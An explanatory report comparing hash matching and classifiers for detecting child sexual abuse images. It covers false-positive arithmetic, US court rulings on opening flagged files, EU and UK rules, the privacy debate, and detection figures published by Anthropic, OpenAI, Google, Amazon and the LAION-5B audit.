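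Grimm compared the reporting data that technology companies publish with NCMEC's counts or the companies' own earlier figures. About half of the organisations in the study released meaningful and reasonably accurate data. The others published nothing useful or released data with severe problems.

### What an appeal can check

To settle a dispute over a match, someone with lawful access can check whether the listed item is illegal and whether the user's picture is a copy of it. If the item was listed by mistake, the list's operator can delete its code, which prevents the same error for everyone else. NCMEC did this with the 59 items its auditors rejected.

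The user can't make these checks and has to trust the company and the list's operator to look again. The company and the operator can do this properly only if the operator has kept the original.

A classifier has no list entry to delete when it makes a mistake, so the company can either exempt that one picture or retrain the model, which may change its decisions about many other pictures. If the company hasn't kept the old version of the model, it may be unable to reproduce the score that led to the report. A reviewer can only judge the picture afresh, and in Mark's case the reviewer repeated the original error.

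### When police open a file that nobody has viewed

In the United States, the difference between a match and a human judgement also affects what the police may do. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not by private companies. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), officers may repeat a private party's search without a warrant but generally need one to go further.

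Federal appeals courts disagree about whether officers go beyond a company's own search when they open a file that its software has matched but no employee has viewed.

| Case | Court | Did opening the file need a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Reddick* (2018) | Fifth Circuit | No |
| *United States v. Miller* (2020) | Sixth Circuit | No |
| *United States v. Wilson* (2021) | Ninth Circuit | Yes |
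| *United States v. Maher* (2024) | Second Circuit | Yes, but the court allowed the evidence |

In *Reddick*, Microsoft's PhotoDNA had matched files that a man stored online. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that the detective already knew from the match what the files were, so opening them only confirmed it. In *Miller*, which concerned files in a Gmail account, the Sixth Circuit asked whether the match made it virtually certain that the files were what Google had reported. The court decided that the match did, on the evidence presented.

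The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Wilson*, holding that an agent had gone beyond Google's search by opening four email attachments that Google had matched. Google had passed on little more than a general category for them. The agent learned exactly what they showed by opening them, then used that description to apply for a search warrant. A California state court had already reached the opposite conclusion about the same search. In *Maher*, the Second Circuit also rejected the government's argument that Google's match was enough, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

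The reasoning in *Reddick* and *Miller* is strongest for a cryptographic hash match. A PhotoDNA match is less certain. Because Microsoft keeps the matching threshold secret, a defendant can hardly test whether such a match is "virtually certain" to be right.

None of the four courts decided what police may do with a classifier's flag, and no federal appeals court appears to have ruled on whether they may open an image that only a classifier has flagged. *Reddick* would be hard to extend to such a case, because a classifier's flag doesn't match the image to one that someone has already seen, and at the precision in the example it would be wrong more than 99% of the time. The flag alone would hardly justify a warrant either.

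A company can avoid the problem by having an employee view the picture first. Officers can then usually view it without a warrant, because they are only repeating what the employee did. Human review protects some users from false reports, but it also makes it easier for the police to open the files of users the company does report.

### Known and new material in EU law

EU law also requires more human review when material is new. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) lets messaging and webmail providers search for abuse material and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. A person must confirm new material or suspected grooming before the provider reports it. The regulation sets no such condition for material already identified as abuse.

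In the example, this rule would send the classifier's 100,000 false alarms to the company's reviewers instead of the police. The rule offers less protection against a collision. The regulation describes a match as a "positive hit" against a database of verified material and sets no limit on how far apart the codes may be, so a provider could treat a harmless picture with a similar code as known material and report it without anyone looking at it.

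Providers must also keep errors as low as possible, correct them without delay and give users a way to complain. They may keep data about a suspected case for at most 12 months. They must publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology they use. The first reports are due in early 2027, six months after the regulation took effect. If companies comply, outsiders will be able to compare matching and classifiers on real traffic instead of relying on assumed rates.

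The regulation doesn't cover audio or end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. It applies to communication between people, so it probably doesn't govern a chatbot company's checks on pictures that users send to its model.

An earlier version of these rules expired on 3 April 2026, after Parliament and the member states failed to agree on an extension. The Council, which represents the member states, approved the replacement on 23 July, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. The new rules apply until 3 April 2028.

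The permanent rules are still under negotiation. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), at least nine governments want providers to be free to look for known material, new material and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some want to allow known material only. Parliament also wants to limit searches to known material, and to allow them only for specific users and with advance approval. A judge would have to give this approval, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026).

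A law limited to known material would allow hash matching but not classifiers that look for new images. The choice between the two techniques is therefore one of the main points in dispute, though the negotiators mostly describe it as a choice about which content the law should cover.

The next round of talks is scheduled for 8 December. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, writes that Ireland, which chairs the Council, has now proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect them. If the talks fail, the temporary regulation stays in force.

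### Known and new material in Britain

Britain is moving towards wider use of both techniques. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends hash matching for more services than before and makes clear that pornography sites with user uploads should use it. It also recommends that some services use technology to detect previously unidentified abuse images.

The recommendation on new images is the narrower of the two. It applies to large platforms and only to content that users share publicly, according to Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. Ofcom sent the draft rules to the government the day it announced them, and they will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

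Under the same rules, platforms must permanently ban adults they find sharing abuse material. Martin describes exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report images someone sent them. A permanent ban makes a false alarm more harmful to the user, so a platform that relies on a classifier will need careful review and a working appeals process.

Ofcom also proposed automatic detection of fraud, but dropped the idea because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for abuse images. It plans to consult on other harms in spring 2027.

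Under a separate power, Ofcom can order a company to use an accredited tool to find abuse material, including in private messages. In May 2026, Ofcom published its final advice on how accurate these tools must be. The government's standards came into force in September, but Ofcom has not announced that any tool has met them.

### The privacy objection and the child-protection reply

Many critics object to checking everyone's messages, however accurate the filter is. The German Bar Association says that mass surveillance without suspicion is incompatible with the rule of law even when providers carry it out voluntarily. According to Reuter, its president, Stefan von Raumer, wants every search to require a judge's order based on concrete suspicion against particular people. He would also limit searches to known material and protect lawyers' communications with their clients.

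Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the scanning plans, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists have also urged the EU to abandon what they call indiscriminate scanning. The temporary regulation itself supports part of their objection, since its preamble describes voluntary scanning as an interference with all users' privacy that the law has to justify.

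Child-protection organisations reply that the tools are narrow and that failing to use them also harms people. Sexton, of the IWF, writes that the technologies "cannot be used to facilitate mass surveillance and do not break encryption". He says a matching system checks whether a number is in a database without viewing personal content, and that each new upload of an old image continues the abuse of the child in it. He also calls for human oversight and "robust redress mechanisms for false positives".

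Nearly 250 child-rights organisations warned that the gap in EU law would weaken efforts to protect children, according to Digital Watch's *EU lapse in child safety rules raises concerns*. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that the director of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed "grave concerns" about its effect on investigations.

Sexton's description of a number in a database fits hash matching well, but not classifiers, which have to analyse what each picture shows. His reply is therefore a weaker defence of searching for new material, where false alarms are also far more common. It also doesn't answer von Raumer's main objection, which would apply even to a matcher that never made a mistake, because the system would still check the messages of people whom nobody suspects. But under von Raumer's proposal, companies could search only the accounts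 of existing suspects, so they would no longer find offenders whom the police learn about only because a filter flagged something they sent.

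## How deployed systems combine the two

Companies that search for both known and new abuse images usually check each upload against a hash list first. A classifier then scores whatever doesn't match, people review what the classifier flags, and the company adds confirmed images to the hash list. Google describes most of this sequence in its help pages. It uses hash matching for known material and AI for new material, and its staff review every newly identified item before the company acts on it.

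### What each step saves

Running a hash lookup first hardly reduces the classifier's work, though the lookup takes little compute. In the earlier example of 100 million uploads, the matcher flagged about 75 (65 real items and ten false matches), so the classifier would still have to score all the rest. The first check in Constitutional Classifiers++ also takes little compute, but it saves much more because it clears most exchanges. A hash lookup can't clear images this way, because a picture that matches nothing on the list may still be a new abuse image.

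The lookup mainly saves human effort. Somebody has already judged each listed image, so a company can act on a match without having a reviewer judge it again. Some companies still have people check matches. Jasper (2022) wrote in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that Google's reviewers confirm hash matches as well as the images its AI finds.

The classifier narrows 100 million uploads to about 100,000, few enough for people to review, and the reviewers keep most of the false alarms from reaching the police.

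Once a reviewer confirms an image, adding its code to the list saves later work. The matcher can then catch every new copy within its threshold, including edited copies that the classifier would score too low to flag. Google may also share the code with NCMEC, so that another company can recognise the image the first time someone uploads it there.

Text filters combine the steps differently. BloomScrub uses a language model to rewrite the passages its lookup finds, and Rapid Response uses a few confirmed jailbreaks to retrain a classifier.

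### How a mistake gets onto the list

A reviewer who wrongly confirms that a picture breaks the rules normally harms one user. If the company also adds the picture's fingerprint to its match list, the mistake affects everyone who uploads a copy, and the company may no longer ask a person to check those uploads.

Meta made this kind of mistake with a political cartoon. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a drawing of police officers beating someone. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in one of the company's "banks" of forbidden content, according to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The cartoon broke no rule, so Meta should never have put it in the bank. Of the 215 users who appealed its removal, 98% succeeded, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

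Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes several remedies, including a "circuit breaker" that some of its teams use to suspend a listed picture after a few successful appeals, until someone reviews it again. Meta also keeps "ignore" banks of harmless pictures that its systems should leave alone. It refused to publish error rates for each bank, arguing that they could confuse people without more context.

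A circuit breaker works only if users appeal and win, and Mark, the father in San Francisco, lost his appeal. Google tries to catch mistakes earlier. Jasper wrote that the company independently reviews every hash it receives, including those from NCMEC and the IWF, before using it.

### When one flag is enough

Most combined systems act when either filter flags an item. Suppose users upload 100 abuse images, 50 of which are on the list, and the classifier would catch 80 of the 100. The matcher's miss rate m₁ is then 0.5 and the classifier's miss rate m₂ is 0.2. If the two filters fail independently,

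share missed by both = m₁ × m₂ = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1,

so ten images get through. The false positive rates f₁ and f₂ roughly add:

share of harmless items flagged = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ ≈ f₁ + f₂.

If the matcher's false-alarm rate is one in 10 million and the classifier's is one in 1,000, as assumed earlier, the total is 0.10001%. Adding the matcher to a system that already has a classifier therefore causes almost no extra false alarms, but adding the classifier to a matcher-only system multiplies them by about 10,000.

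Fingerprint matching and a classifier fail independently only if the classifier recognises unlisted images as well as listed ones. That is doubtful, because developers train classifiers on images that somebody has already confirmed, which are also the images most likely to be on a list. Suppose fingerprint matching catches the 50 of 100 prohibited images that are on a list, and the classifier catches 80 of the 100. If the classifier catches 40 from each group, 10 images get past both filters, but if it catches 49 listed images and only 31 unlisted ones, 19 do.

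| Of 100 abuse images | Independent failures | Overlapping failures |
|---|---|---|
| Listed images the classifier catches | 40 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Unlisted images the classifier catches | 40 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Missed when either flag is enough | 10 | 19 |
| Caught when both flags are required | 40 | 49 |

The general formula adds a term for the correlation ρ between the two filters' misses:

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

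In the second case, ρ is 0.45. If ρ were 0.5, the highest value possible with these miss rates, the classifier would catch every listed image and the list would add no detections. The classifier would score 80% in all these cases on a test that mixes listed and unlisted images, so an operator has to test it separately on unlisted images.

A company could instead require both filters to flag an item. If their errors were independent, the false positive rate would fall to f₁ × f₂, or one in 10 billion. The real rate would probably be higher, since both filters may flag a harmless beach photograph that resembles a listed image. The system would also miss every unlisted image. Requiring agreement makes more sense for deciding whether to report someone than for deciding whether to refuse an upload.

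### Anthropic's split between known and new material

Few AI companies publish how many abuse images each method finds. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026 and divided them into three categories (Anthropic, 2026).

| Category | Reports | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | 12,614 | 83.7% |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 | 13.4% |
| Other, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 | 1.3% |
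| In no listed category | 254 | 1.7% |

Anthropic doesn't explain why the categories fall 254 short of the total.

The 2,018 reports suggest that the classifier is useful, because a hash list alone would probably have missed that material. But Anthropic can't calculate either method's miss rate from these counts, because abuse images that get past its filters generate no reports.

The split also depends on which method an image is counted under when both could have found it. Suppose users upload 1,000 listed images and 200 unlisted ones, and a classifier would catch 90% of each. If the matcher runs first, it finds 1,000 images and the classifier finds 180. If the classifier runs first, it finds 1,080 and the matcher finds 100. The system finds the same 1,180 images in either order.

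Anthropic doesn't specify which of the two methods it runs first. But it defines the classifier category as material identified by machine learning "rather than hash comparison", so that category probably counts only material that hash matching missed. If Anthropic adopted a longer hash list, the classifier's share of identified material could fall even if the classifier had improved.

The reports also don't show how often the filters flag harmless images. Anthropic says 42,000 of 398,000 appeals against account bans succeeded in the same six months, but those figures cover every kind of ban.

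Anthropic counted 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024 and 613 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and its reports for both periods listed hash matching as the only method. The total rose to 5,005 in the second half of 2025, when Anthropic (2026) listed classifiers as well.

Those figures count pieces of content, while the 2026 figure counts reports. One report can contain several images, and a company can report the same image more than once, so the change from 5,005 to 15,079 doesn't mean detections tripled. The new classifier can't account for most of the 2026 total, since hash matching alone produced 12,614 reports. More users, longer hash lists or a different threshold could have contributed.

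Anthropic's figures cover only its own services. Cloud companies that offer Claude run their own checks. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier, separate from Anthropic's filters, that checks requests to the Claude models Google hosts for suspected abuse images.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI combines hash lists, some its own and some from Thorn, with Thorn's classifier and its own models.

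OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC and 126,226 pieces of content for January to June 2026. The number of reports rose 69% from a year earlier, when OpenAI counted 75,027 reports and 74,559 pieces of content. OpenAI doesn't break down either total by detection method, and some reports may have involved neither image matching nor image classifiers, because OpenAI also reports users who ask for abuse material without uploading any.

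OpenAI sent more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic. The totals depend on how many people use each service, what they can upload, and how each company groups its findings, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's filters work better. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) advises companies to combine related files into one report for each user or incident. A company that started doing so would send fewer reports even if it found just as much material.

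In 2024, Google reported more than 600 hash-matched items that people had uploaded as prompts to its generative AI products, according to its *Progress update* (2025). It also uses machine learning to find prompts and uploads related to child abuse, but has not published a count of what this finds.

### Amazon's million false matches

In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before training its models on them. It sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports of possible abuse material without first having people review the flagged items. When people later reviewed them, they confirmed only 4,376, or about one in 250, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

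Amazon's errors came from hash matching, not a classifier. A spokesperson said that Amazon deliberately used "an over-inclusive threshold for scanning", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg story from before the retraction. Since cryptographic hashes have no threshold, this implies that Amazon used perceptual hashes. If it scanned at least two billion items, it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,800. But abuse images were so rare that 99.6% of the matches were still wrong.

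A loose threshold may be acceptable for cleaning training data, but it is a poor basis for a report. NCMEC told Bloomberg that it could do nothing with Amazon's reports because they contained almost no information about where the material came from.

The reports also distorted the statistics. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, and most came from Amazon. False matches therefore accounted for much of the apparent surge in abuse material.

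At 30 seconds per item, reviewing every match before reporting it would have taken about 9,150 hours. Amazon could have reduced that time by running a classifier on the matches and sending reviewers the most likely ones first. Amazon (2026) wrote in a letter to the US Senate that it had since introduced "additional filtering mechanisms", but didn't describe them. It already has people verify matches for Amazon Photos, its storage service.

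### Searching LAION-5B

When lookups are the bottleneck, a system can reverse the usual order and run the classifier before hash matching. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory study, used classifier scores to decide which images to check against a hash list. The study examined training data rather than live traffic. It searched LAION-5B, a public dataset of about 5.8 billion links to images with captions, parts of which developers had used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

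Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that he checked images through Microsoft's online PhotoDNA service, which by default accepted about five requests a second. At that rate, checking the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the dataset, had already scored each image on how likely it was to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. Thiel used these scores and the images' captions to check the most likely abuse material first.

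The Canadian Centre for Child Protection reviewed the matches, so the Stanford team never had to view the images. Thiel then used the confirmed images to find others with similar embeddings and checked those with PhotoDNA too. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one part of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 similar images, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those, or about one in 22, but only 43 were distinct images.

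For images that PhotoDNA didn't match, Thiel used Thorn's classifier to choose candidates for the Canadian centre to review. He also compared NCMEC's cryptographic hashes with codes already stored in the dataset. In all, the study found 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

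These counts probably miss some images. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, and the search concentrated on images with high scores. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what the study found.

LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. This time it compared the stored codes for the whole dataset with the hash lists, regardless of the images' scores. LAION (2024) reports 1,129 matches with the Canadian centre's list, 18 with the IWF's and 1,714 with hashes that Thiel supplied. The lists overlapped, so LAION removed 2,236 links in total.

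LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on links to abuse images known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. The original dataset may have contained more abuse images than that, because the hashes were cryptographic and could find only exact copies of known images.

To remove more of what the hash lists missed, LAION also deleted images that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords in their text. Together with the hash matches, this removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the dataset, which is about 29,000 entries for every link that matched a hash.

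LAION chose 0.95 because it found that nearly all the matches scored above 0.99 and none below 0.95. But its own log of the work lists 92 samples from Thiel that scored below 0.95. The score filter would have left those 92 in the dataset, so LAION needed the hashes to remove them.
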